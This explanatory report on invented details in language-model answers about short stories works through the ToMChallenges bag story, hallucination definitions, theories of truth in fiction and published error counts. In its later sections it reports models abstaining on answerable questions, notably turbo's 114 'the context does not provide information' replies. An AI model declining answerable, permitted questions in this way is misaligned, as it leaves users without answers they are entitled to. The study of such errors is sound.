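# Hallucinated details in language-model reading comprehension

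## How a language model answers questions about a story

*ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) tested whether language models could keep track of what the characters in a story believe. Given a short story about a backpack, one model wrote that the backpack held a note reading "This backpack belongs to Norina", although the story contained no note. The paper cites this as an example of hallucination, the usual word for a statement that a model produces without support. The note is an invented detail, meaning an object, event, motive or fact that an answer asserts but that a reader cannot get from the text, even with ordinary knowledge about the world.

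People often give a language model a passage, such as a contract or a chapter of a novel, and ask a question about it, expecting the answer to come from that passage. Answering questions about a story of a few sentences is a small version of the same task.

### From prompt to answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces a token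 that marks the end.

A language model answers a question the same way it produces any other text, by continuing its input, called the prompt. The prompt can contain a question followed by a cue such as "A:", and the model's continuation is the answer. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model should assign a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added to the text, to "Darwin". For a question about a story, the prompt also contains the story. The model receives both as one continuous string, usually with the question at the end.

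If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write in a more compact form:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor depends on the passage, because the passage is part of x. Every factor after the first also depends on the words the model has already produced. If an answer has begun "In the bag there was a vest and", the name of a second object becomes a likely continuation, whether or not the story mentions one. No term in the product measures whether the passage supports the answer, so support affects the answer only by making a token more probable.

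The program usually chooses tokens with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When the temperature is near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. Ma and colleagues set it to zero, so each token describing the note in the backpack was the one the model had given the highest probability, not an unlikely one picked by chance.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Instruction tuning continues this process on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then adjusts the model towards the kind of response that people preferred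 when they compared two. A prompt changes only the input text and the network's activations (its temporary internal activity), not the weights. The weights encode English, storytelling conventions and a great deal about the world, but a new story is available to the model only while that story is in the prompt.

Researchers call the two sources contextual knowledge (from the prompt) and parametric knowledge (from the model's weights, or parameters). Any answer about a story needs both, since even answering "a vest" requires knowing English, which the model did not learn from the story.

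Researchers partly understand how the contextual part works. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight Llama and Qwen models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the markers that belong together at the point where the text names the drink. To answer the question, the model uses the character's and container's markers to find the drink's marker, then uses that marker to retrieve the drink.

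The researchers ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them from the last layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", the second story's drink, and the same kind of swap worked in all 80 cases. Copying them from somewhat earlier layers produced "beer", which was the wrong answer to both questions. At that stage the activations encoded a position in the story, and the model retrieved whatever drink was at that position. This is good evidence that a model can look things up in a story. However, the experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what happens inside the model when its answer includes an object that isn't in the story.

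Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and that researchers still understand poorly when this happens. The task seems to matter. In her group's work, conflicts often pushed models towards the supplied text when they were checking claims, but the models relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer. The prompt's wording also matters. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a claim's content fixed and varied only the authority that the prompt gave it, which shifted which source the models followed. They reproduced 30–68% of that shift by swapping activations tied to authority between matched prompts.

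Contextual and parametric knowledge are harder to distinguish in a model's output than the terms suggest. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) adopts the common working rule that whatever the prompt entails counts as contextual knowledge and everything else in the output counts as parametric. The rule is convenient because it needs only the text. But it counts the note in the backpack as parametric knowledge, even though the model invented the note. The rule actually separates output that the prompt supports from output that it doesn't. Because it makes no assumption about how the model stores anything, it cannot identify where an invented detail came from.

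### The bag story

From here on, this report uses a story printed by Ma and colleagues as its example. Neila finds a bag labeled "plate" in an attic and cannot see what is inside. She opens it and finds a vest and no plate. She closes the bag and puts it back. Then Juanita comes into the attic and sees the bag.

The plot follows the Smarties test, which the psychologists Gopnik and Astington introduced in 1988. A child sees a sweet box, learns that it holds crayons, and is asked what someone who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. Younger children tend to answer "crayons", while older ones understand that the other person can judge only by the label.

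The easiest question about the bag is what was in it. The correct answer is "a vest." If a model answers "a plate," a reader can point to the sentence that rules it out. But if it answers "a vest and a key" (an answer made up for illustration), no sentence in the story rules out the key, and the reader can object only that no sentence supports it. Such an answer is easy to accept because it contains the correct one, so a grader who looks for the word "vest" will find it.

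### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

The term "hallucination" entered computing through computer vision, where it originally had a positive sense and described programs filling in missing detail in blurred images. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces that history and gives what became the standard definition for text, output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey argues that the term from psychology fits because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise reads as fluently as the rest of the output.

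The definition depends on faithfulness, which is agreement with the passage, whether or not the passage is true. Factuality is agreement with the real world. Some earlier work judged factuality against the source text, which makes the two words mean the same thing and doesn't work for stories. The answer "Neila found a vest in the bag" is faithful to the story but false about the world, because Ma and colleagues made Neila up. Conversely, a model might add that "Juanita" is a Spanish diminutive of "Juana", which is true but which nothing in the story supports.

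The two standards can also conflict. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, the faithful answer is "Mars", even though it is false. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the games were held there, because the user asked what the document says.

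The older division of hallucinations into two kinds comes from research on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that the document does not contain. Its example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, which names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary included "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines pieces of the article. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic hallucination because no Nigel appears in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

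Ji and colleagues kept the two names but changed the test. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Most people now quote this version, often as if it were the original. The two tests usually agree, but they classify the answer "Juanita took out the vest" differently. Every piece of it comes from the story, so it is intrinsic by the 2020 test. But the story breaks off with Juanita looking at the bag and does not rule out that she opened it next, so the answer is extrinsic by the 2022 test.

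In 2025, Bang and colleagues changed the definitions again. They use "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt, including output that the prompt merely fails to support, and "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data. Agnimo and colleagues adopted these definitions in 2026. Under the three sets of definitions, answers about the bag get the following labels.

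| Answer | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A plate" | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "A vest and a key" | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Juanita took out the vest" | intrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |

Even the last column simplifies its source. The 2025 definition of "extrinsic" keeps the old remark that the prompt can neither support nor refute such output, which is also true of the key. Other writers have dropped the pair of terms. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead divides hallucinations into "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. It is safer to speak of contradictions, which the passage rules out, and invented details, which it does not mention.

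### Why stories make a clean test

With news, an unsupported addition may well be true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. The annotators found hallucinated material in 73–79% of the systems' summaries and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' summaries were the articles' opening sentences, and they included things the journalists knew but did not repeat later in the article. One system also added a true detail when it dated the London election to 2016, though the article gives no year. Annotators had to consult sources such as Wikipedia and Google to find out which of the systems' additions were true. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information absent from the article, were false, but Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept the true ones if they made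 for a better summary.

Ma and colleagues assembled the story about Neila's bag from a template, with names from a corpus, so no outside source can show what was in the bag or support an answer key that the story does not. For the events of a newly written story, the question of factuality does not arise, and the text is the main authority. Readers still need some outside knowledge to make sense of the story, such as that a closed bag hides its contents.

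It also matters whether a story is newly written. Augenstein points out that models have often trained on the tests that researchers later give them, and can then recall an answer without working it out. The bag story has been public since 2023, and its plot is decades older. A famous tale would be worse, because a model that reads a retelling of *Cinderella* in which nobody loses a shoe may still mention the glass slipper. The slipper could at least be traced to other versions of the tale, whereas nobody has identified a source for the note in the backpack.

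## What counts as a detail absent from the story

Under the definition of an invented detail, a reader may draw on ordinary knowledge of the world as well as the passage. Ordinary knowledge is the hard part of the definition. No story states everything that is true in it, and a reader who added nothing to the story about Neila's bag would barely understand it. A guess presented as a guess ("perhaps there was a note") is not an invented detail, because it makes no claim about the story.

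When Ma and colleagues graded free-text answers, their annotators accepted an answer only if it was correct and contained no information "that can not be inferred from the narrative". Whether an added detail is acceptable therefore depends on what "inferred" means, which the rule doesn't define. One model answered that Neila "would expect to find a surprise inside", and the researchers classed this answer as miscellaneous and left it out of their error analysis.

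### Labels for support

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more exact set of labels, developed for summaries because annotators kept disagreeing about how much outside knowledge a faithful sentence may draw on. In one example, a news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket find the summary fully supported, while other readers find no mention of six Masters wins in the article.

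In the definitions, D is the passage, E is knowledge about the world, and s is the sentence being tested. "D ⊨ s" means that D logically implies s, so s is true in every situation where D is true. "D ⊭ s" means that D does not logically imply s, and "¬s" means "not s".

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s |
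| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent in D |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s and D ⊭ ¬s, and D together with E does not imply s |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D together with E implies s |
| Ambiguous | different readings of s or D lead to different labels |

A summary that says a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" is ambiguous. The article supports the summary if 2007 refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. Another label covers sentences that state no facts, such as an offer to tell the user more.

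Most sentences about the bag are easy to sort. "There was a vest in the bag" is explicitly supported, or very nearly, since the story says Neila opened the bag and found a vest. "The label was wrong" is implicitly supported, because the story says the label reads "plate" and the bag contains no plate, but never states that the label is wrong. "There was a plate in the bag" is contradicting. "Neila was disappointed" is fabricated, because the story doesn't mention her feelings, and nothing we know about people implies that someone who opens a bag labeled "plate" would mind finding a vest.

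"The attic was under a roof" could be classed as either implicitly supported or out-dependent. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E and treat it as part of every passage, so the classification depends on whether one regards the definition of an attic, a room under a roof, as vocabulary or as a fact about buildings. "Neila had a heart" is a clearer example of an out-dependent sentence, since it needs the biological fact that people have hearts.

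The out-dependent label also covers imported knowledge, which is true but not drawn from the story. If E implies a sentence by itself, then D and E together imply it too, so "Paris is the capital of France" is out-dependent on the bag story. The label marks such a sentence as true but doesn't indicate whether it belongs in an answer.

### Why the note is hard

By these conditions, "There was also a note in the bag" is fabricated. The story says that Neila found a vest, but not that she found only a vest, so it could continue with "Under the vest lay a note" without contradicting itself.

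Most readers would still say that the bag held only a vest. They assume that a narrator who tells us what Neila found has mentioned everything worth mentioning. Linguists call this kind of assumption an implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not a logical implication, without contradicting herself. Ding and colleagues treat pragmatic knowledge, which includes knowledge of implicatures, as part of the passage, yet they define their labels by logical implication. An annotator who lets implicatures count will conclude that the story rules out a note and change the note's label from "fabricated" to "contradicting".

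The form of the answer also affects whether an invented detail is only an addition to the story or part of a contradiction. Suppose a bag in the story contains a vest, and someone asks the model "What was in the bag?" If the model answers "A vest and a note," it has added an object. Answering just "A note" is worse, because people normally take the answer to such a question as a complete list. That answer therefore implies that there was no vest, which contradicts the story.

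This second verdict also rests on an implicature, that the answer lists everything in the bag. Anyone who uses it to reject "A note" must explain why "found a vest" isn't a complete list too. If it were, even "A vest and a note" would contradict the story. One reasonable explanation is that the question asks for the contents of the bag, so an incomplete answer fails, whereas a narrator doesn't have to list everything. But this is a difference of degree. Ma and colleagues did not have to decide whether "A note" contradicts the story, because their category of hallucination includes both information that a reader cannot infer and information that contradicts the story. A study that counts inventions separately has to break each answer into its claims, including the unspoken claim that the list is complete.

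### Why strict implication is too narrow

Accepting only what the story logically implies would avoid these problems, but it would reject much of what the test's own answer key requires, along with the note and Neila's disappointment with it. For example, the key requires the answer "a plate" when a model is asked what Juanita would expect to find in the bag. The story doesn't imply this, because Juanita might be unable to read, she might distrust labels, or Neila might have told her about the vest. One model applied roughly this standard to a similar story, replying that the context gave no information on where Juanita would look for a towel. Ma and colleagues counted such replies as errors and called them overly conservative.

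Philosophers call this the problem of truth in fiction. It is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes does not have a third nostril, although Arthur Conan Doyle never says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) explains why truth in a story can't be defined by the test for out-dependent sentences, which is whether the story and the facts about the real world together imply the sentence. In the real world, no detective named Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, so the facts contradict the stories. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including the sentence that Neila's bag held a note.

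Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that D and E do not conflict. The assumption is reasonable for news articles but false for any story about fictional people. This causes little trouble in the bag story, because an annotator unconsciously drops the fact that Neila never existed. But if the story is about a talking frog, someone has to decide which facts about frogs to keep.

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed a way to decide. He treats "Holmes was a detective" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes was a detective", and asks when the longer sentence is true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In some of these worlds, a person tells the Holmes stories, word for word, as a report of known fact.

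Satık's *The fourth wall against possibilism on truth-in-fiction* sets out Lewis's first formula and its successors. The first formula counts a sentence as true in the story if it is true in every world where someone tells the story as fact. This comes close to strict implication and is too narrow for the same reason. Neila has three arms in some of the worlds where someone tells the bag story as fact, so the formula doesn't make it true in the story that she has two.

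The next formula therefore adds similarity to the real world. A sentence s is true in a story if, among the worlds where people tell the story as known fact, some world where s is true is more like ours than any world where s is false. Neila's heart counts as part of the story, because a world where she lacks one differs from ours for no reason. Juanita's expectation counts too, since people in our world usually believe the labels they see. The formula leaves some details undecided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Holmes has a liver on this account, but it is not true in the stories that his liver is of average size.

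Neila's disappointment also seems undecided, because a world in which she sighs at the vest is no stranger than one in which she shrugs. The note is a little harder to classify. A bag with a vest and a note in it isn't unusual, which suggests that the story leaves the matter open. Someone could argue that most bags of old clothes contain no notes, so the worlds without one are closer to ours. Lewis's formula gives no measure of closeness that would settle this. On either view, "there was a note" fails the test, so a model that generates this claim has added something that isn't true in the story.

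The formula also makes too much true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then the formula makes this true in the Holmes stories, although nobody knows the number. Lewis offered a second version that replaces the real world with the beliefs that nearly everyone in the author's community openly shared. This version excludes the hair count, since nobody had a belief about the exact number. But it implies that God exists in any Victorian novel that doesn't raise the question, because Victorian England was openly religious. The two versions hardly differ for a story written in 2023 about a bag.

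The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan named Lewis's idea the principle of minimal departure, the term used in narrative studies. Readers imagine the world of a story as like their own except where the text describes a difference. In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, Ryan gives the example of Charles Bovary, whom readers picture with two legs because Flaubert would have mentioned it if he had only one.

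She also identifies the principle's weak point, which is that it helps readers infer what a thing in a story is like but is a poor guide to which things the story contains. In *Don Quixote*, an innkeeper asks the hero for money. Don Quixote replies that he has none, since he has never read of a knight who carried any. The innkeeper answers that the romances leave money out because the need for it is too obvious to mention. Ryan agrees that if a story has inns, they charge their guests, as real inns do, but she doubts that the old romances have inns at all. Similarly, if there is a note in Neila's bag, minimal departure lets us infer that somebody wrote it, but it gives us no reason to think that there is a note.

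Borrowing from other stories has the same limit. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) allows that a dragon in a tale may breathe fire because dragons in other tales do, even if this tale never mentions it, but the tale must include the dragon.

Ryan's solution is to sort inferences into necessary, forbidden and permitted ones. It is necessary that Charles Bovary has two legs and forbidden that he has one. The reader may give his wife Emma blue eyes or brown. The note and the disappointment are also permitted, but only as things a reader imagines. The philosopher Stacie Friend makes this limit explicit in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*. She argues that a reader is free to picture Gulliver with blue eyes, but it isn't true in the book that they are blue, because a reader who had to choose between blue and not blue would have no obligation to choose either. A model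 that reports the note makes the mistake of presenting one permitted way of picturing the scene as part of the story.

Friend also cites evidence that readers do fill in stories from the real world, though unevenly. Weisberg and Goodstein gave people three short stories, ranging from realistic to highly unrealistic, and asked whether facts the stories never mentioned, such as that people have hearts, were true in them. Participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts for the realistic story, but only about half of the scientific facts for the other two. Minimal departure therefore describes a strong tendency, with exceptions even for realistic stories. Annotators who disagree about outside knowledge are behaving much as other readers do.

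D'Alessandro argues in *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction* that only what a text states, or what its statements imply, can be true in it. His argument relies on sequels. In *The Hobbit*, Bilbo finds a ring that makes him invisible, and *The Lord of the Rings* later made it true that he had found the One Ring. A sequel could likewise give Holmes a third nostril, and we would find this silly but not inconsistent with the earlier stories. If it had already been true in those stories that he lacked one, the sequel would have contradicted them, so D'Alessandro concludes that this was never true.

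Applied to the bag, the argument gives a welcome result and an unwelcome one. A sequel could reveal a note under the vest, so "the bag held only a vest" goes beyond the story just as "there was also a note" does. But a sequel could also reveal that Neila is a robot, so the argument also condemns "Neila had a heart". To my mind the better conclusion would be that

 sequels can overturn an inference that a reader was entitled to make. Someone who answers a question about a story answers it from the story as it stands, and D'Alessandro himself grants that his view has a problem that may leave no substantial truths in fiction at all.

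Another complaint is that minimal departure fills stories with irrelevant facts. The critic Richard Walsh wants to limit readers to inferences worth making. Ryan replies that he gives no standard for deciding which those are. In question answering, however, an inference is worth making if it helps answer the question. The facts that Neila has a heart and that Paris is the capital of France may both pass Lewis's test, but neither helps a reader work out what was in the bag.

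### What readers add as they read

Psychologists study which inferences people make while reading. A bridging inference connects two parts of a text that would otherwise not fit together. When the story says that Neila opened the bag and found a vest, the reader infers that the vest was in the bag. An elaborative inference adds a plausible detail that is not needed to make sense of the text, such as that the vest was old or that Neila was disappointed.

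Researchers long disputed how much readers add to a text without trying. In "Inference During Reading" (1992), Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff defended what they called the minimalist hypothesis, that readers, unless they have a special goal, automatically make only the inferences that connect neighboring sentences or rest on information that comes to mind quickly and easily. Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso replied in "Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension" (1994) with a constructionist theory. They argued that readers look for explanations of why things happen and try to make the whole text cohere, and therefore routinely infer characters' goals, the causes of events and characters' emotional reactions, but usually not what will happen next or which tool somebody used.

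In the story, Neila can't see what is in a bag and then opens it. The sentence "Neila opened the bag to see what was inside" adds a motive that the story doesn't state. Constructionists expect readers to infer this goal because it explains the action. Minimalists expect the inference only if the idea comes to mind easily, since the story's two sentences connect well enough without it. Strict implication would make the motive a fabrication, which seems harsh. On Lewis's account, the motive is very probably true in the story, because people who can't see into a bag and then open it generally want to look. The sentence "Neila opened the bag because she needed a plate for her lunch" has no such support, so its motive is invented.

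Emotions are harder to classify. Friend describes experiments by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson in which people read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. People read a following sentence faster when it mentioned Tom's guilt than when it mentioned his pride or shyness. In another experiment, they read only the story and then pronounced a single word, and they were slower when the word didn't match the implied emotion. This suggests that they had inferred the guilt while reading, as constructionists would predict. But Tom has a strong reason to feel guilty, whereas Neila's story gives her no stake in the plate, so the finding lends little support to the inference that she is disappointed.

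The sentences about the bag come out as follows.

| Sentence | Support label | Minimal departure | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a vest in the bag | explicitly supported | necessary | bridging |
| The label was wrong | implicitly supported | necessary | bridging |
| The attic was under a roof | implicitly supported or out-dependent | necessary | elaborative |
| Neila was disappointed | fabricated | permitted | elaborative |
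| There was a plate in the bag | contradicting | forbidden | neither |
| There was also a note in the bag | fabricated | permitted | elaborative |

The roof and the note are grouped together in the last column, so the psychologists' distinction cannot serve as a test for invented details, which was never its purpose. A reader may never think about the roof even though it is part of the story's world, or may feel sure that Neila was disappointed even though the story doesn't support it. The support labels and minimal departure agree much more closely, including about the note. For questions about stories, the workable standard is that a detail is supported if the passage implies it, or if the story's world would differ from the ordinary world for no reason without it.

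### How much depends on where the line falls

Ding and colleagues applied their labels in VeriGray, a collection of 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. They took the documents and existing model-written summaries from an earlier collection, FaithBench, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labeled the sentences and searched the web for outside knowledge. They had to cite a reliable page to label a sentence out-dependent. A second annotator reviewed each label, and five language models flagged possible mistakes in the clearer categories for the annotators to recheck.

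Across all the models, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly supported. About 15% were unfaithful, and most of these were fabrications (12%) rather than contradictions. Another 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The unfaithful share was about 6% for GPT-5, 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

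For GPT-5, 16% of sentences were in the gray zone, meaning out-dependent or ambiguous, which is more than twice its share of unfaithful ones. Counting them all as errors would raise its error rate from 6% to about 22%. This strict count is defensible because the prompt required the models to rely solely on the text of the passage, and a sentence that needs a web page to confirm it breaks that instruction even if it is true.

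*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had tried to deal with the gray zone in another way. It collected ten models' summaries of 66 passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, and gave annotators two labels between "consistent" and "unwanted". A "benign" hallucination is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. A "questionable" one is a case whose classification may depend on whom you ask.

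The ranking of the models depended on which labels were counted as errors. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, the fourth-lowest rate among the ten models. When they also counted questionable and benign ones, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o. These rates are high because the collection contains only difficult cases and one bad phrase was enough to mark a whole summary, so they aren't comparable with VeriGray's rates for single sentences.

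Ding and colleagues object that the two intermediate labels are too vague to apply consistently. One passage described the Booker Prize as being in its 46th year, and the summary dated the shortlist to 2014. All the FaithBench annotators labelled this consistent, although a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year. Another passage mentioned an explosion at a factory in July 2013, and the summary called it the last explosion there. Two of three annotators chose "questionable", but Ding and colleagues label it "out-dependent" because outside knowledge can establish whether it was the last.

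The agreement figures support the objection. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but 0.58 when they treated "questionable" as a separate category and merged "benign" with "consistent". They acknowledge that the field needs a better set of labels. The "benign" label is also a problem because it includes whatever logical reasoning supports. In the bag story, an annotator could call "The label was wrong" a benign hallucination, even though the story implies it.

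VeriGray's definitions are clearer, but applying them still requires judgment. The boundary between language and world knowledge is uncertain, as in the earlier example of the attic's roof. E is also very large if it includes anything a web search can find, because it then covers the rules of golf as well as the fact that people have hearts.

### Reports and continuations

An addition isn't wrong just because one of these labels applies to it. If someone asks a model to continue the bag story, and it writes that Juanita opened the bag and found a note under the vest, it has made no mistake, even though this note is as absent from the original story as the one in the answer was. In his postscripts, Lewis describes fiction as a shared game of make-believe with at least two roles. The storyteller pretends to pass on information about real events, and the audience pretends to learn from it. A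 model that continues the story takes the storyteller's role, so what it adds becomes part of the new, longer story, whereas a model that answers a question takes the audience's role and can't add a note to the story by saying there was one.

Some tests blur the roles of reader and storyteller. In one format that Ma and colleagues used, the prompt told the model to complete a paragraph, gave the whole bag story and then broke off at "In the bag, there was". Their graders expected "a vest" and, as with answers to questions, counted anything that a reader could not infer from the story against the model. The sentence about the note may have come from a completion, because it begins "In the backpack, there was", much as that prompt ends, and their error analysis pools completions with answers to direct questions. If it did, a storyteller could have followed the model's instruction by adding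 a note.

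## Invented details in short false-belief stories

The completion prompt was one of six formats Ma and colleagues used to ask the same models the same questions. They were testing theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend, and some of the wrong answers contained invented details. They published the accuracy for each format and the number of errors of each kind, but not how many of each kind occurred in each format. These figures give a rate of invention and some reason to suspect that the completion prompt contributed to it.

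### Sixty stories, six questions, six formats

Ma and colleagues wrote two templates for false-belief stories, in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be untrue, and filled in each with 30 sets of names, places and objects. One is the Smarties template used for the bag story. The other follows the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced in 1985. In one story from this second template, Neila and Juanita find a towel in a closet in the attic. Juanita leaves, and Neila moves the towel to a cabinet. When Juanita comes back, she should look for the towel in the closet, because she didn't see Neila move it.

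Each story has six questions. In the bag story, the first two ask what was in the bag and what was supposed to be in it. The next two ask what Neila and Juanita would each expect to find, and the last two ask what each would think the other expects.

Three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 ("davinci" below), gpt-3.5-turbo ("turbo" below) and GPT-4, each produced 2,160 answers. They answered every question in six ways: filling in a blank, choosing between two options, judging two statements true or false, judging them again with written reasoning, answering a direct question, and completing a paragraph. The models could write up to two tokens when choosing between options and up to 50 when answering a direct question or completing a paragraph, which left room for invented details such as a vest and a note.

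A program graded the answers in the most constrained formats, and people checked its grades. People graded the freer answers, and "a vest and a key" is wrong under their rule against information that a reader can't infer.

Because grading by hand is slow, Ma and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-4. Its instructions describe the two templates and repeat the rule about inference. For each story, it writes out the correct answers to all six questions before comparing the model's answer with them. It agreed with the human graders on every direct question, but on only 95.7% of the Sally-Anne completions and 91.4% of the Smarties completions. Invented details may be no more common than the grader's mistakes, so it is poorly suited to counting them.

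### The error counts

Ma and colleagues analyzed errors only in the direct questions and the completions, since the other formats left little to analyze. With 30 stories, six questions and two formats, each model gave 360 such answers per template.

They sorted the errors into three kinds. In a "true failure" of theory of mind, the answer credits a character with knowledge that she couldn't have, as young children's answers do. An "overly conservative" answer is an abstention, which means that the model declines to answer or replies that the story doesn't tell. The third kind is hallucination, and their example is the sentence 'In the backpack, there was a note that said, "This backpack belongs to Norina".'

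| Model | Template | True failures | Abstentions | Hallucinations | Hallucinations per 360 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Sally-Anne | 136 | 0 | 4 | 1.1% |
| davinci | Smarties | 58 | 6 | 1 | 0.3% |
| turbo | Sally-Anne | 66 | 3 | 14 | 3.9% |
| turbo | Smarties | 0 | 114 | 38 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | Sally-Anne | 15 | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Smarties | 18 | 17 | 11 | 3.1% |

Across both templates, hallucinations made up 0.7% of davinci's answers, 7.2% of turbo's and 1.5% of GPT-4's. Davinci also made 194 true failures, so its low hallucination rate does not indicate good reading. Its wrong answers usually named a container or an object from the story.

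Turbo's results on the Smarties stories are the strangest in the table. It made no true failures. All its errors were abstentions or hallucinations, and it produced more of each than any other combination of model and template. Turbo therefore doesn't fit on a simple scale from cautious to reckless, where a model that often replies that the story doesn't say would be expected to add few details.

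### Which format produced the inventions

On the Smarties stories, turbo was right in 37% of its answers to direct questions and 78% of its completions. Each format had 180 answers, so turbo gave about 113 wrong answers to questions and about 40 wrong completions. These counts are close to its totals of 114 abstentions and 38 hallucinations. The simplest explanation is that turbo abstained when it had a question to answer and invented details when it had a paragraph to complete.

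This is an inference, and the arithmetic proves only part of it. There were at most 40 wrong completions, so at least 74 of the 114 abstentions must have been answers to questions. But all 38 hallucinations could also have been answers to questions, as long as a similar number of abstentions were completions. The close match within both pairs of numbers favors the simple split.

GPT-4's Sally-Anne accuracies show a similar match. They imply 28 or 29 wrong answers to questions and 14 or 15 wrong completions, compared with 28 abstentions and 15 true failures. GPT-4's Smarties results fit more than one split, so they don't help.

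The wording of the answers supports the same conclusion. The abstention that Ma and colleagues quote begins "The context does not provide information", and the prompt for direct questions used the word "context", while the completion prompt did not. The opening words of the sentence about the note had already suggested that it was a completion.

In five of the six combinations of model and template, the three kinds of error add up to the number of wrong answers that the accuracies imply. The exception is turbo's Sally-Anne answers, where they add up to 83 but the accuracies imply about 72. Some answers may have had two kinds of error, or one of the figures may be a misprint, so such sums may not be fully reliable.

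If the simple split is right, much of turbo's 10.6% may come from continuing the story, which is one way to interpret the completion prompt, rather than from misreading it. The rate for answers to questions, which is what matters to someone asking about a contract, could then be close to zero for this model and template. But Ma and colleagues' graders had some reason to be strict, because the paragraph had already stated what was in the bag, and most people would finish the sentence with "a vest".

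Some of the abstentions may also be responses to a real problem with the questions. Ma and colleagues print six Smarties questions, four of which begin "After Juanita opened the bag". The story ends with Juanita seeing the bag, so these questions add an event that isn't in the story. This also undermines the false-belief test, because someone who has opened the bag no longer expects to find a plate in it. The answer key still lists "a plate". The wording can't be the whole explanation, however, since GPT-4 received the same wording and abstained only 17 times.

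### What the rates can bear

The 7.2% is roughly an upper limit on how often turbo invented details, because the hallucination category also includes contradictions. The published counts don't show how many of the 52 hallucinations added something to a story and how many contradicted something in it.

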